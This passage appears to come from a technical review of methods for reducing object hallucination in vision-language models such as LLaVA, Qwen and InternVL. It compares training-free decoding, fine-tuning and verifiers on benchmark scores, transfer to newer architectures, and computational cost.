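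Caption length probably accounts for much of the CHAIR-s gap between Li and colleagues and Yin and colleagues. Their CHAIR-i scores are almost equal (9.8% and 10%), so about the same share of the mentioned objects was wrong. At that rate, longer captions would produce a higher CHAIR-s. *Look Clearly Before Answering* (2026) reports a large effect of length on Qwen2.5-VL, where CHAIR-s with the attention-based method VAF rose from 16.4% at 32 tokens to 30.4% at 64.

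The low figure from Bendre and colleagues is harder to explain. Their results are close to those of Li and colleagues and Yin and colleagues on LLaVA-1.5 (49.2% to 51.0% across the three studies) and fairly close on InternVL3 (28.4% to 31.6%), so the difference seems specific to their Qwen runs. Scoring rules may matter too. Qwen3-VL mentions the colour orange so often that *Robustness of Internal Signals for Hallucination Detection in Vision-Language Models* (2026) leaves the word out of its main analyses to avoid CHAIR's miscounts. A study of a Qwen model that keeps the word will report more hallucinations than one that drops it.

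### Six methods under one protocol

Fazli and colleagues ran all six methods themselves on the 7B versions of LLaVA-NeXT, LLaVA-1.5 and InstructBLIP instead of copying figures from elsewhere. VCD and M3ID use contrastive decoding, AGLA and CAAC adjust attention, and CEI and AFTER modify hidden states. The researchers describe all six as training-free, although AFTER includes a small network trained on AMBER data. CAAC and CEI are their own methods. Each cell in the table gives CHAIR-s, then recall.

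| Method | LLaVA-NeXT | LLaVA-1.5 | InstructBLIP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unmodified | 33.0% / 64.7% | 46.6% / 79.6% | 50.8% / 75.7% |
| VCD | 42.6% / 69.9% | 53.8% / 80.0% | 59.2% / 74.8% |
| M3ID | 40.8% / 65.2% | 56.2% / 82.2% | 69.8% / 74.0% |
| AGLA | 29.6% / 59.4% | 55.2% / 78.2% | 51.0% / 72.4% |
| CAAC | 30.0% / 64.8% | 38.2% / 74.4% | 38.6% / 72.8% |
| CEI | 30.6% / 64.5% | 31.0% / 68.6% | 30.4% / 69.2% |
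| AFTER | 25.8% / 62.9% | 39.6% / 76.5% | 30.6% / 69.4% |

On LLaVA-NeXT, hallucination and recall tend to rise and fall together, with a correlation of 0.73, but this is based on only seven points and falls to 0.47 without VCD. The correlation is stronger on LLaVA-1.5, at 0.90 when calculated from the scores in the table. Every method that lowered CHAIR-s on LLaVA-1.5 or InstructBLIP also lowered recall.

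CAAC and CEI kept recall almost unchanged on LLaVA-NeXT, but they lowered CHAIR-s by only 3.0 and 2.4 points, or 15 and 12 fewer captions with hallucinated objects. CEI's CHAIR-i worsened from 9.1% to 9.8%. On LLaVA-1.5, CAAC's recall fell by 5 points, whereas the original CAAC paper reported no loss.

Fazli and colleagues call this pattern "risk suppression", meaning that a model avoids errors by making fewer specific claims. The captions don't always get shorter. AFTER lengthened LLaVA-NeXT's captions from 173 to 216 tokens on average, yet they named fewer of the objects actually in the image.

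The study used each method's default settings, even on models for which nobody had tuned them. Better settings might change individual results, though most users probably start with the defaults. The study also covered only older 7B models and didn't include fine-tuned LVLMs or verifiers such as Woodpecker.

### How many real objects each method loses

A method that lowers recall may do more than make the model mention fewer objects. On LLaVA-1.5, CEI lowered CHAIR-i from 14.8% to 9.5%. CHAIR-i would have stayed the same if CEI had removed real and absent objects in equal proportion, so the objects it removed were absent from the image more often than average.

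AMBER's scores make it possible to estimate this trade-off for fine-tuning and verifiers too. Cover already measures the real objects, and the number of absent ones per 100 annotated objects is roughly:

absent objects = Cover × CHAIR / (1 − CHAIR)

This gives 51.0 × 0.078 / 0.922 = 4.3 for the unmodified LLaVA-1.5 in *Generate, but Verify*. For REVERSE at its default threshold, it gives 52.2 × 0.060 / 0.940 = 3.3, which is 23% fewer. The estimates are approximate because AMBER averages the scores over captions. The next table compares each method with the baseline from the same source, which removes some of the differences between test settings.

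| Approach | Method | Change in absent objects | Change in real objects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training-free | OPERA | −9% | −3% |
| Training-free | CAAC | −29% | −1% |
| Training-free | CEI | −31% | −3% |
| Supervised fine-tuning | End-of-sequence loss | −39% | −4% |
| Preference fine-tuning | RLAIF-V | −64% | −2% |
| Preference fine-tuning | OPA-DPO | −75% | −7% |
| External verifier | Woodpecker | −16% | −4% |
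| Fine-tuning and self-checking | REVERSE, default threshold | −23% | +2% |
| Fine-tuning and self-checking | REVERSE, stricter threshold | −74% | −47% |

By this estimate, the best preference-trained models remove far more mentions of absent objects than the training-free methods do, with a similar or slightly larger loss of detail. OPA-DPO and the stricter version of REVERSE remove about the same share of these mentions, but REVERSE also loses almost half of the mentions of real objects.

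Fine-tuning doesn't guarantee a good trade-off. AVES-DPO lowered LLaVA-1.5's Cover by about a fifth. LLaVA-RLHF, an earlier model that Sun and colleagues trained with reinforcement learning, hallucinated more than the unmodified model when Yang and colleagues tested it. Its Hal was 46.6%, compared with 34.7% for the unmodified model, and its Cover was less than two points higher.

Results for verifiers also vary widely. Woodpecker removes few mentions of objects that aren't in the image. But CLOSE, at its milder setting, cut Hal by almost three-quarters with little loss of Cover, partly because it checked only the objects that AMBER scores.

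Cover is an incomplete measure of detail because it counts annotated objects and ignores colours, positions and text. A caption can therefore become vaguer without its Cover score falling.

### General ability

Fazli and colleagues used MMStar, a set of 1,500 multiple-choice questions, to test whether the six methods affect other skills. Its developers removed questions that a model could answer from the text alone. MMStar has 250 questions in each of six categories: coarse perception, fine-grained perception, instance reasoning, logical reasoning, science and technology, and mathematics.

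If a method makes the model attend more closely to the image, fine-grained perception should benefit most. Of the 18 combinations of method and model, only M3ID on LLaVA-1.5 (4.4 points) and CEI on LLaVA-NeXT (1.2 points) gained more than one point in this category. Fourteen lost accuracy, and the average change was a loss of 1.5 points.

Many of these changes are too small to mean much, since one point is only 2.5 questions. The test is also very hard for these models. Guessing among four options would give 25%, and the unmodified LLaVA-1.5 scored 27.2% on fine-grained perception and 19.6% on mathematics, so it had little ability in either area for a method to damage.

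The coarse perception questions are more informative because LLaVA-1.5 answered 56.8% of them correctly. CAAC lowered that to 48.8%, a loss of 20 correct answers, while the other five methods stayed within about a point of the unmodified model. VCD and CEI each lowered InstructBLIP's average over all six categories by more than 3 points, and AGLA raised it by 1.8 points. No method improved the average on more than one of the three models.

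Other tests of training-free methods also gave mixed results. In *Look Clearly Before Answering*, VCD raised LLaVA-1.5's total on MME from 1,648 to 1,673 but lowered its reasoning score from 360 to 328. SDPR, the method introduced in that paper, raised both, to 1,856 and 402. Yin and colleagues report that DMAS raised LLaVA-1.5's accuracy on science questions from 52.75% to 62.27%, and on MMVP, a test of visual weaknesses in LVLMs, from 30.3% to 54.3%. On MM-Vet, which has open-ended questions, DMAS raised the score by only 0.4 points. DMAS takes its steering vectors from multiple-choice and yes/no questions, so it may mainly help the model choose between given answers.

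Fine-tuning seems to do little harm to LLaVA-1.5-7B's general ability, but researchers have tested this with different benchmarks. OPA-DPO left the LLaVA-Bench score almost unchanged, and AVES-DPO slightly raised the score on MME's perception tasks. *Generate, but Verify* reports that HALVA, which trains on injected errors, improved F1 on AMBER's yes/no questions from 74.7 to 83.4. On visually difficult questions in HaloQuest, HALVA lowered accuracy by about 2 points, compared with 8 for REVERSE at its default threshold.

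Woodpecker has the worst figures. *Generate, but Verify* reports that with Woodpecker, the model's scores fell from 648.3 to 366.7 on MME's hallucination subtasks and from 74.7 to 67.0 on AMBER's yes/no questions. Woodpecker's developers had reported a large gain on the same MME subtasks for the original LLaVA. If Woodpecker's answers came mostly from its detector, as the earlier results suggest, they shouldn't get this much worse with a better LVLM. One possible cause is a difference in how the test parses the corrected answers.

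### Stories, where invention is wanted

All the captioning tests count any mention of an absent object as a mistake, but a user who asks for a story about a photograph wants the model to invent things. *VOPE* (Long, Shan and colleagues, 2025) introduces a test for such tasks. The LVLM writes a caption, an inference about the scene or a story for each of 5,000 COCO images. It then answers yes or no to whether each object it mentioned is in the image.

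In one example, the model writes a story about a car crossing a river and mentions the sun, which isn't visible. If the model later answers that there is no sun in the image, VOPE counts the sun as legitimate imagination. If it answers "yes", VOPE counts a hallucination. The benchmark has three scores:

- Hal-D = absent objects ÷ all objects that the model says are in the image
- Hal-I = present objects ÷ all objects that the model says are not in the image
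- Exp = objects that the model says are not in the image ÷ all objects mentioned

Long and colleagues call both kinds of error hallucination, but Hal-I rises when the model denies that an object is there when it is, not when the model invents one. The table shows their results for stories written by LLaVA-1.5.

| Method | Hal-D | Hal-I | Exp |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy decoding | 19.6% | 13.6% | 8.1% |
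| VCD | 17.7% | 19.1% | 11.5% |
| OPERA | 19.7% | 13.8% | 8.5% |
| HALC | 17.6% | 15.1% | 8.4% |
| VTI (fixed steering vectors) | 12.1% | 25.5% | 6.4% |

Long and colleagues conclude that existing methods don't solve hallucination in imaginative tasks, because none of them lowers Hal-I. VTI's results look especially bad, but Hal-I covers only the few objects the model says are absent. Combining the scores shows that the model misjudged about 19% of all the objects in its stories with greedy decoding and 13% with VTI.

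VTI also made the stories less imaginative. Objects that the model had invented and correctly recognised as absent from the image fell from about 7.0% of all mentions to 4.8%, whereas with VCD they rose to 9.3%. Suppressing absent objects can therefore improve captions but make stories duller.

HALC is the only method in the VOPE experiments that uses an object detector, and it barely changed the share of invented objects. Long and colleagues did not test Woodpecker, which would probably remove invented objects from a story because its detector can't find them in the photograph. They also tested no fine-tuned models, so it is unknown whether preference training on faithful descriptions makes LLaVA-1.5's stories less inventive.

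## Transfer to other model architectures

Most evidence so far comes from LLaVA-1.5, a 2023 model. Transfer to another LVLM can mean that the same code runs, that the same settings work, or that the gain persists, and the first two don't guarantee the third. Kim and colleagues replace the least attended value vectors in the image encoder. They measured attention from the encoder's CLS token, a summary token that Qwen2.5-VL's encoder lacks, so for that model they averaged the attention from all visual tokens instead. With this change the method ran, and the 25% setting chosen for LLaVA-1.5 did no damage, but CHAIR-s fell by only 1.6 points, compared with 14.2 on LLaVA-1.5-7B.

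### What differs between models

The connector determines what a visual token represents. With a projection, as in LLaVA and Shikra, a method can mask the token for one image patch or direct attention to it. With a Q-Former, as in InstructBLIP, no token stands for a particular patch, so targeting a patch in this way has no clear meaning inside the language model.

The number of image tokens also depends on how a model handles resolution. LLaVA-1.5 always produces 576, while LLaVA-NeXT (LLaVA-1.6) adds tiles cut from a larger version of the image, for up to 2,880. Qwen2-VL and its successors process images at close to their original resolution, so their token count varies by image. A setting expressed as a share of the tokens adapts to these differences, whereas a fixed number, such as the three most attended tokens, covers far less of the image when there are thousands.

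Layer numbers don't transfer between models either. On LLaVA-1.5, Yin and colleagues found the strongest heads for their truthfulness vector mostly in layer 30 and those for visual perception in layer 31. Another model may have a different number of layers or handle these functions in different ones. Steering vectors have to be rebuilt for each model, because the entries of one model's hidden states don't correspond to those of another.

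A confidence threshold that works for one model may not suit another. *Generate, but Verify* gives REVERSE a higher threshold on Qwen2.5-VL than on LLaVA models because the same probability doesn't correspond to the same risk of error in both. The problem was more severe for CLOSE.

Fine-tuning avoids most of these difficulties because the training loss requires only the model's output probabilities, but it must be repeated for every new model. External verifiers that work on finished text depend least on the LVLM's design.

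### DoLa on LLaVA and Qwen

DoLa, short for "decoding by contrasting layers", is a training-free method designed for text-only language models. It applies the model's output step to an earlier layer as well as the last one, then favours tokens whose probability has risen between the two:

score(y) = log p(y | last layer) − log p(y | earlier layer)

Suppose the last layer gives "chair" 62% and "bench" 38%, while an earlier layer gave them 80% and 20%. DoLa divides the last layer's probabilities by the earlier layer's, which gives 0.62 / 0.80 = 0.78 for "chair" and 0.38 / 0.20 = 1.9 for "bench". Rescaled to sum to 1, these ratios give "bench" 71%. DoLa chooses the earlier layer whose prediction differs most from the final one, and it removes implausible tokens with a cutoff like VCD's. The method assumes that later layers add correct knowledge, which may be less true of some models than others.

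*Generate, but Verify* tests DoLa on three base models. They include LLaVA-MORE, a version of LLaVA built on Llama 3.1, and a Qwen model that the paper's team fine-tuned on LLaVA's instruction data.

| Base model | CHAIR-i | CHAIR-s | POPE F1 | HaloQuest, correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 15.4% → 14.1% | 50.0% → 51.6% | 85.9 → 85.7 | 22.6% → 22.9% |
| LLaVA-MORE-8B | 14.4% → 13.8% | 52.0% → 51.8% | 85.1 → 85.2 | 22.4% → 22.8% |
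| Qwen2.5-VL-3B, fine-tuned | 12.2% → 14.0% | 45.8% → 47.6% | 87.1 → 78.8 | 33.5% → 27.4% |

DoLa hardly changed either LLaVA model and slightly raised CHAIR-s on one, which is weak support for the paper's conclusion that it reduces hallucination in Llama-based models. The paper also concludes that DoLa doesn't generalize well to Qwen2.5-VL, and the evidence for this is clearer, especially the loss of more than 8 points on POPE. On AMBER, the share of Qwen's descriptions with an error fell from 35.9% to 31.4%, but Cover also fell, from 51.7% to 48.1%, and the share of mentioned objects that were absent rose from 7.7% to 9.7%. The test included only one Qwen model, so the poor transfer could be due to the model family, its size or the extra fine-tuning.

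### Smaller gains on newer models

Steering has transferred better than DoLa. DMAS lowered CHAIR-s on all four newer LVLMs that Yin and colleagues tested with greedy decoding. The table lists those results alongside those for Kim and colleagues' value replacement.

| Base model | CHAIR-s with DMAS | CHAIR-s with value replacement |
|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 51.0% → 30.8% | 45.0% → 30.8% |
| LLaVA-1.5-13B | 45.0% → 38.0% | 41.0% → 32.2% |
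| Mantis | 44.6% → 34.8% | – |
| Idefics3 | 49.9% → 45.2% | – |
| Qwen2.5-VL | 47.4% → 43.2% | 31.4% → 29.8% |
| InternVL3 (DMAS) or InternVL2.5 | 28.4% → 26.4% | 28.6% → 27.8% |

DMAS and value replacement both help LLaVA-1.5-7B most. On the InternVL models, the improvements amount to ten captions out of 500 for DMAS and four for value replacement, which could easily be chance. Other models may gain less partly because they hallucinate less to begin with, but this can't be the whole explanation. In the DMAS tests, Qwen2.5-VL started with nearly as high a CHAIR-s as LLaVA-1.5-7B but improved only a fifth as much. Its initial CHAIR-i was lower (10% against 15.2%), so its captions probably mentioned more objects, with fewer errors per object.

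DMAS also helped Qwen-VL less than LLaVA-1.5 on tasks other than captioning. It raised LLaVA-1.5's accuracy on MMVP by 24 points, but the older Qwen-VL gained only 2.3, from 41.0% to 43.3%. On science questions, LLaVA-1.5 gained 9.5 points and Qwen-VL gained 1.6. Qwen-VL also depended more on choosing a vector to suit the question. When Yin and colleagues merged all the truthfulness vectors into one, Qwen-VL scored lower on MME's position questions than the unmodified model.

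DMAS's settings don't simply carry over to other models, and the grid search for them covers 726 combinations. Value replacement is easier to transfer because it used the same 25% ratio for every model in the table. It also preserved the object F1 of Qwen2.5-VL (75.5 to 75.9) and InternVL2.5 (76.3 before and after). The published POPE scores show an apparent loss of almost 4 points on adversarial questions for InternVL2.5, but this is probably due to a misprint, because the unmodified model's adversarial score (89.6) is higher than its score on the easier popular questions (88.68).

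Contrastive decoding does worse than either method on newer models, since greedy decoding alone beat VCD and SID on both Qwen2.5-VL and InternVL3. None of the six methods that Fazli and colleagues tested on MMStar improved general ability on more than one of three models.

### When most layers have no attention map

Lei, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *See Only When Needed*, tested an attention method on a more radical change of architecture. Their method, context-aware attention intervention (CAI), builds on PAI, which raises the raw attention scores of all visual tokens by the same proportion. CAI gives each visual token its own weight w:

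new s = s + w × |s|

CAI weights each visual token by its cosine similarity to the current text token at the bottom of the language model. A sigmoid keeps this weight between 0.27 and 0.73, so even the least relevant patch gets a substantial boost, which makes the formula less selective than the idea behind it. CAI acts only in deep layers, and only when the model's prediction at the preceding layer is uncertain, as measured by entropy.

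The connector seems to matter for captions. With a limit of 128 tokens, CAI lowered CHAIR-s from 56.6% to 39.6% on LLaVA-1.5 but only from 54.2% to 52.8% on InstructBLIP, and PAI and ONLY made InstructBLIP slightly worse. This fits the concern about Q-Formers, but training-free methods can still help a model that uses one. CAI raised InstructBLIP's score on MME's hallucination subtasks from 453 to 510, and in tests by Fazli and colleagues, CAAC and CEI lowered its CHAIR-s by 12 and 20 points respectively.

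Qwen3.5-4B, from a family released in February 2026, uses ordinary softmax attention in only eight of its 32 layers. The other 24 use gated linear attention, which compresses earlier tokens into a running state instead of computing a weight for each one, so they have no attention map to edit. Lei and colleagues tried two workarounds: adjusting the gates of the linear layers, and applying CAI only in the deep softmax layers.

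| Qwen3.5-4B | CHAIR-s, 64 tokens | CHAIR-s, 128 tokens | CHAIR-i, 128 tokens | MME (out of 800) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unmodified | 18.6% | 36.2% | 12.6% | 685.00 |
| PAI | 18.4% | 37.2% | 12.3% | 691.66 |
| CAI on the linear layers' gates | 17.2% | 35.0% | 14.4% | 700.00 |
| CAI in deep softmax layers only | 16.6% | 29.8% | 11.4% | 720.00 |

The original code runs on only a few of the network's layers, but editing those was enough to reduce hallucination. The same settings were used for both benchmarks. At 128 tokens, CHAIR-s fell by a relative 18%, compared with 30% on LLaVA-1.5.

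The size of the effect is uncertain, partly because Lei and colleagues don't report recall, so the captions may have named fewer real objects. They also don't state how they decoded. Their scores for the unmodified LLaVA-1.5 resemble those that other studies got by sampling, and CAI's optional contrast with a text-only pass can make sampling less random, which may explain part of the effect. CAI without the contrast still lowered CHAIR-s to 43.6% on LLaVA-1.5, but they don't report this version for Qwen3.5.

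One proposal for new models is to start 85% of the way through the layers and set the entropy threshold at the mean plus half a standard deviation of the entropy of the tokens already generated. On a 32-layer model, the first rule gives layer 27, which was also the best starting layer in the search on LLaVA-1.5. These rules could remove the need to tune each model separately, but the published results use fixed settings.

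### Older methods on Qwen3-VL and InternVL3.5

Mao and colleagues ran five earlier methods as baselines for Kestrel on the 8B versions of Qwen3-VL and InternVL3.5. The table shows the change from each unmodified model. The POPE figures are averages of the published scores over the benchmark's nine combinations of image source and question type. The MME changes are calculated from the sum of the four hallucination subtask scores, because some printed totals contain errors.

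| Method | POPE, Qwen3-VL | POPE, InternVL3.5 | MME, Qwen3-VL | MME, InternVL3.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VCD | +1.2 | +1.4 | +5.00 | – |
| OPERA | +1.9 | +1.5 | +11.67 | −5.00 |
| RITUAL | −3.4 | +1.5 | +5.00 | −5.00 |
| DeGF | +0.7 | +1.4 | 0 | −16.67 |
| Woodpecker | +1.3 | +1.5 | 0 | −28.32 |

The POPE gains on InternVL3.5 may not come from the methods themselves, although most of the methods appear to transfer well on this benchmark. Noise, a beam-search penalty, a transformed image, a generated image and an object detector all add between 1.4 and 1.5 points. Five unrelated corrections are unlikely to produce such similar gains by chance. A more likely cause is something the five runs shared and the baseline lacked, such as the decoding settings or the prompt wording.

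RITUAL has the least consistent results. It lowered Qwen3-VL's accuracy in all nine combinations and raised InternVL3.5's in all nine. RITUAL adds predictions from a transformed image, so its effect may depend on how well the model's encoder processes such images, although nobody has tested this explanation on these two models.

On MME, none of the four methods with a usable total improved InternVL3.5. OPERA and RITUAL each lowered its score by 5 points, which is negligible because a single wrong answer can have that effect. DeGF's loss is equivalent to about four answers out of 240, and Woodpecker's to about nine. Woodpecker's score fell most on position, where its vision models were already weak, and also fell on counting and colour. InternVL3.5 began with 743 points out of 800, so a weaker model that checks its answers has few errors to correct and could make many correct answers wrong.

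The version of Woodpecker in this test was also modified. Mao and colleagues replaced every component except the visual checks with Qwen3-VL, which did the work previously done by GPT-3.5. Such changes are easy to make in a pipeline of separate models, but the result applies to this new combination.

A better verifier can still help. Kestrel, which uses the newer SAM 3, improved both models on both benchmarks. Giving Qwen3-VL only a zoom tool raised its MME score by almost 12 points but lowered its accuracy on adversarial A-OKVQA questions from 81.87% to 78.03%.

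### Repeating a training recipe

Fine-tuned weights are specific to one model, but the training data, loss and order of steps can transfer to another. Repeating the procedure fairly is hard when a developer releases a model but not the data used to train it.

REVERSE had to be trained differently on Qwen2.5-VL than on the two LLaVA models because Alibaba has not released Qwen2.5-VL's instruction data. For the LLaVA models, its developers started from versions that had not yet been instruction-tuned, trained them on LLaVA's instruction data with REVERSE's labels added, and compared the results with the ordinary LLaVA models. For Qwen2.5-VL, they fine-tuned the finished 3B model twice, once on 100,000 ordinary LLaVA samples and once on a matching set with REVERSE's labels.

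This comparison isolates the effect of the labels, but its baseline is a retrained Qwen model rather than the released one. The retrained baseline scored 550 on MME's hallucination subtasks, while the Qwen2.5-VL in Yin and colleagues' tests scored 698. Part of that gap may come from a difference in model size, and part from replacing Qwen's own training with older and simpler data. It is therefore unknown whether REVERSE would improve the released model.

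REVERSE also reduced hallucination on other models, though less than on LLaVA-1.5. It lowered CHAIR-i by a relative 33% on LLaVA-1.5, from 15.4% to 10.3%, but by only 15% on LLaVA-MORE and 14% on the retrained Qwen. The Qwen version was trained on less than a tenth as many samples, which could explain some of its smaller gain. That can't explain the LLaVA-MORE result, because LLaVA-MORE was trained on the full dataset.

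Obliviate raised POPEv2 accuracy on models from 2 to 72 billion parameters but barely changed the captions of the newer models. *Hallucination Mitigation for Large Vision-Language Models via Implicit Feature Stabilization* (Sarker, Ibn Sultan and colleagues, 2026) reports a more encouraging result. Its method, INFUSE, uses 2,000 pairs of better and worse answers from RLHF-V. The first stage trains the connector to bring each image's features close to the average features of 100 randomly masked copies. It also moves the internal representation of the model's answer towards the better answer and away from the worse ones. The second stage aligns images with their correct texts and adds the ordinary supervised loss. The image encoder stays fixed in both stages.

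| Base model | AMBER CHAIR | AMBER Hal | AMBER Cover |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 7.8% → 4.2% | 36.4% → 28.2% | 51.0% → 61.1% |
| LLaVA-1.6-7B | 8.3% → 3.1% | 48.6% → 24.3% | 61.0% → 68.1% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 5.9% → 2.9% | 26.5% → 13.0% | 62.3% → 67.4% |

Unlike the training-free methods, INFUSE helped the newest model at least as much as it helped LLaVA-1.5, and it raised Cover on all three models. Accuracy on two general tests, VQA-v2 and TextVQA, also rose slightly. If these results hold up, they are the best evidence that a fine-tuning recipe can transfer to other architectures.

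There are reasons to be cautious about the INFUSE results. Sarker and colleagues label the scores for unmodified LLaVA-1.5 as their own runs, but these scores are identical to those in the 2023 AMBER paper. Their unmodified Qwen3-VL hallucinated in 26.5% of responses and covered 62.3% of objects, compared with 60.1% and 74.5% for the same model in the CLOSE study. The descriptions in the INFUSE tests were probably much shorter, so the improvement may not carry over to the long ones that Qwen3-VL can write. The MMHal-Bench scores are also inconsistent. INFUSE's overall grade on Qwen3-VL is 3.82, but its grades for the eight equally large question types average 3.64.

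The experiments also do not establish how much the stabilization contributes. On Qwen3-VL, the first stage alone lowered Hal from 26.5% to 20.1%, and the second lowered it to 13.0%. The second stage includes ordinary supervised training on human-corrected answers, which might have produced much of the improvement by itself.

### Gaps in the tests of current models

Mao et al., Sarker et al. and the CLOSE study used Qwen3-VL-8B, and Lei et al. used Qwen3.5-4B. Some larger Qwen3-VL models use a mixture-of-experts design, which sends each token through only part of the network. This could matter for methods that steer hidden states or edit weights, because the affected parameters may not be used in every prediction.

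The papers cited here don't test OPA-DPO, RLAIF-V or REVERSE on Qwen3-VL, Qwen3.5 or any later Qwen model. This gap is significant because OPA-DPO and RLAIF-V had some of the best results on LLaVA-1.5. Their on-policy data would have to come from the new model, whose errors are rarer and probably different. Sarker and colleagues also note that they tested only one image and one question at a time, and they leave conversations and sets of several images for later work.

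## Cost, speed and access to the model

Training-free methods and external verifiers usually add time to every answer. Fine-tuning is expensive at the start and adds no cost per answer afterwards, but developers have to repeat it for each new model. Which approach is cheaper depends on how many answers a model will give before developers replace it. Many methods can't run on a model that users can reach only through a company's website or programming interface.

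### Extra passes and beam search

The running-time comparison in *ONLY* uses LLaVA-1.5 on one GPU, with captions of up to 128 tokens. Four other studies timed some of the same methods on captions: Zhu and colleagues, Jo and colleagues, *From Token Correction to Claim Admission* (2026), and *Test-Time Hallucination Control in Large Vision-Language Models* (Tamjidi, Dastmalchi and colleagues, 2026). The last column gives the range of their results.

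| Method | Seconds per caption | Relative time | Extra GPU memory | Relative time in the other studies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unmodified | 3.47 | 1.0× | – | – |
| ONLY | 3.70 | 1.1× | 0% | – |
| VCD | 6.97 | 2.0× | 5% | 2.0–2.1× |
| Woodpecker | 10.68 | 3.1× | 49% | – |
| HALC | 22.61 | 6.5× | 54% | 6.5–45× |
| OPERA | 24.70 | 7.1× | 52% | 7.6–12× |

VCD doubles inference time because it runs a second pass, while OPERA's extra computation comes from beam search and rollback. Timing results vary most for HALC. Its computation depends on how many crops and candidate sentences it processes, so different settings could explain the variation.

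The slowdown also depends on the type of question. *CAI* (2025), which introduces a caption-based attention method unrelated to the CAI of Lei and colleagues, measures time per token on POPE's yes/no questions. OPERA took only 1.9 times as long as the unmodified model, probably because a short answer leaves little to go back and rewrite. VCD took 2.7 times as long.

Running the passes in parallel shortens the wait. In *Vision-Language Introspection* (2026), a steering method that needs several passes took 216 milliseconds per token when it ran them one after another and 95 milliseconds when it ran them in parallel, compared with 76 milliseconds for VCD. The parallel version uses more memory and the GPU still does roughly the same amount of work, so it helps a single user waiting for an answer more than it helps a company whose GPUs are already busy.

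### Attention maps, gradients and edited weights

Methods that work on attention weights can also lose speed because they are hard to combine with fast attention code such as FlashAttention, which computes the output in small blocks and never stores the full grid of weights between tokens. PAI changes the raw scores in that grid and OPERA reads the finished weights, so both normally need slower code that stores the full grid.

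The grid of attention weights grows with the square of the number of tokens. LLaVA-NeXT can turn one image into 2,880 tokens, so an image and a prompt can come to about 3,000. That makes 9 million weights per attention head, or 9.2 billion across the 1,024 heads of a 7B model, which would take up 18 GB at two bytes each. A program that handles one layer at a time needs only about 0.6 GB. Each generated token adds only one row to the grid, so most of this memory is needed for processing the image and prompt.

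The published algorithm for attention-space contrastive guidance also computes the full grid, although it needs only the two attention outputs for the newest token, which fast code could compute separately. Jo and colleagues report that the method takes 1.19 times as long per image as the unmodified model, or 1.05 times if applied only in the first eight layers. The 1.19 figure understates the slowdown per word because guidance shortens the captions. The full version took 0.05 seconds per word, compared with 0.03 for the unmodified model.

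Adversarial uncertainty estimation (AUE) looks for unreliable visual tokens by repeatedly computing gradients for each new image, then suppresses them. Kim and colleagues found it much slower on some models than their value replacement method, which needs only one pass through the encoder.

| Base model | Unmodified | AUE | Value replacement |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 3.21 s | 7.31 s | 3.03 s |
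| Qwen2.5-VL | 2.60 s | 33.46 s | 2.71 s |
| InternVL2.5 | 2.30 s | 41.29 s | 2.44 s |

AUE roughly doubles the time on LLaVA-1.5 but multiplies it by 13 on Qwen2.5-VL and by 18 on InternVL2.5, so a time measured on LLaVA-1.5 can badly underestimate the slowdown on a newer model. On Qwen2.5-VL, despite the extra time, AUE's CHAIR-s was only two points lower than that of value replacement.

Adding a steering vector takes little extra time. Yin and colleagues found that DMAS slowed LLaVA-1.5 only slightly at output lengths of 64, 128 and 256 tokens. Editing the weights should not slow generation at all, since the edited matrices are the same size as the originals. In *Spectral Query-Key Product Weight Steering for Training-Free VLM Hallucination Mitigation* (2026), the edit itself took 6 to 10 seconds on each of three models. But Zhu and colleagues measured 3.7 seconds per caption for MPD and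 3.9 for Nullu, compared with 3.1 for the unedited model. Something other than the edit must explain that difference, possibly beam search or longer captions.

### What verifiers add

A verifier needs memory for its own models as well as time to run them. Mao and colleagues measured an average of 18.75 seconds per POPE question for Kestrel, compared with 0.78 for Qwen3-VL alone. Peak memory rose by 23%, from 17,428 to 21,472 MB. Accuracy rose by about two points, so each additional correct answer took 14 minutes of extra GPU time. Stopping after one round would cut the time to 12.00 seconds per question with almost no loss of accuracy.

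Verifiers that check a finished answer also delay when the user sees its first word. A chat service can display VCD's text as the model generates it, but with Woodpecker or Kestrel it has to wait for the check or risk showing an answer that later changes. MRGD can release one sentence at a time, but the LVLM generates 30 candidates for each sentence, so it produces about 30 times as much text.

Tamjidi and colleagues propose a lighter verifier, TTH, which uses CLIP to check words during generation. When at least two of the ten most probable next tokens name objects, CLIP scores how well "a photo of" each object matches the image. TTH rescales these scores to the range of the candidates' logits and combines the two:

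new logit = H × rescaled CLIP score + (1 − H) × original logit

H measures the LVLM's uncertainty among the candidates, from 0 to 1. In the earlier example, "chair" has a logit of 2.5 and "bench" 2.0, which gives an H of 0.96. If CLIP scores "bench" higher, the rescaled scores are 2.5 for "bench" and 2.0 for "chair". The new logits are 2.48 and 2.02, so "bench" ranks first. With only two candidates, however, the rescaling gives the top score to the one CLIP scores higher, even if the difference is tiny.

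TTH processed 0.59 captions per second, compared with 0.72 for greedy decoding alone, 0.09 for OPERA and 0.02 for HALC. But TTH's speed was measured with greedy decoding, while its best CHAIR-s on LLaVA-1.5 came from beam search with three beams.

### What fine-tuning costs

Fine-tuning needs labelled training examples and GPU time. *Mitigating Hallucinations in Large Vision-Language Models via Entity-Centric Multimodal Preference Optimization* (2025) introduces EMPO, a variant of DPO. Training LLaVA-1.5-7B on eight A100 GPUs took 4 hours (32 GPU-hours) with POVID's data and about 12 hours (about 96 GPU-hours) with RLAIF-V's. Labelling each entry took 8.3 seconds of GPU time and cost $0.007, compared with about $0.30 by hand. For 10,000 entries, that comes to 23 GPU-hours and $70, compared with about $3,000 by hand.

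APASI, the method in *Mitigating Hallucinations in Large Vision-Language Models by Self-Injecting Hallucinations* (2025), needs no paid labels. The LVLM describes an image, then, without access to the image, writes false sentences about objects that often appear in similar scenes. The original description is the preferred answer in a DPO pair, and the version with the false sentences is the rejected one. On eight V100 GPUs, each of the two writing stages took 80 minutes and training took six hours, for a total of 69 GPU-hours. Training took eight hours each for LLaVA-1.6-7B and Qwen2-VL-7B, two hours longer than for the first model.

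OPA-DPO uses fewer examples, but each costs more to label. Besides the corrections, Yang and colleagues asked GPT-4V for a description of the image, a copy of every sentence and the reasons for each grade, so developers pay for several times as much text as the answer contains. One published example of this feedback itself includes hallucinations. Using 2,400 samples instead of 4,800 halved the labelling bill but lost some of the benefit, with an AMBER hallucination rate of 15.1% instead of 11.6%. The paper doesn't report training time.

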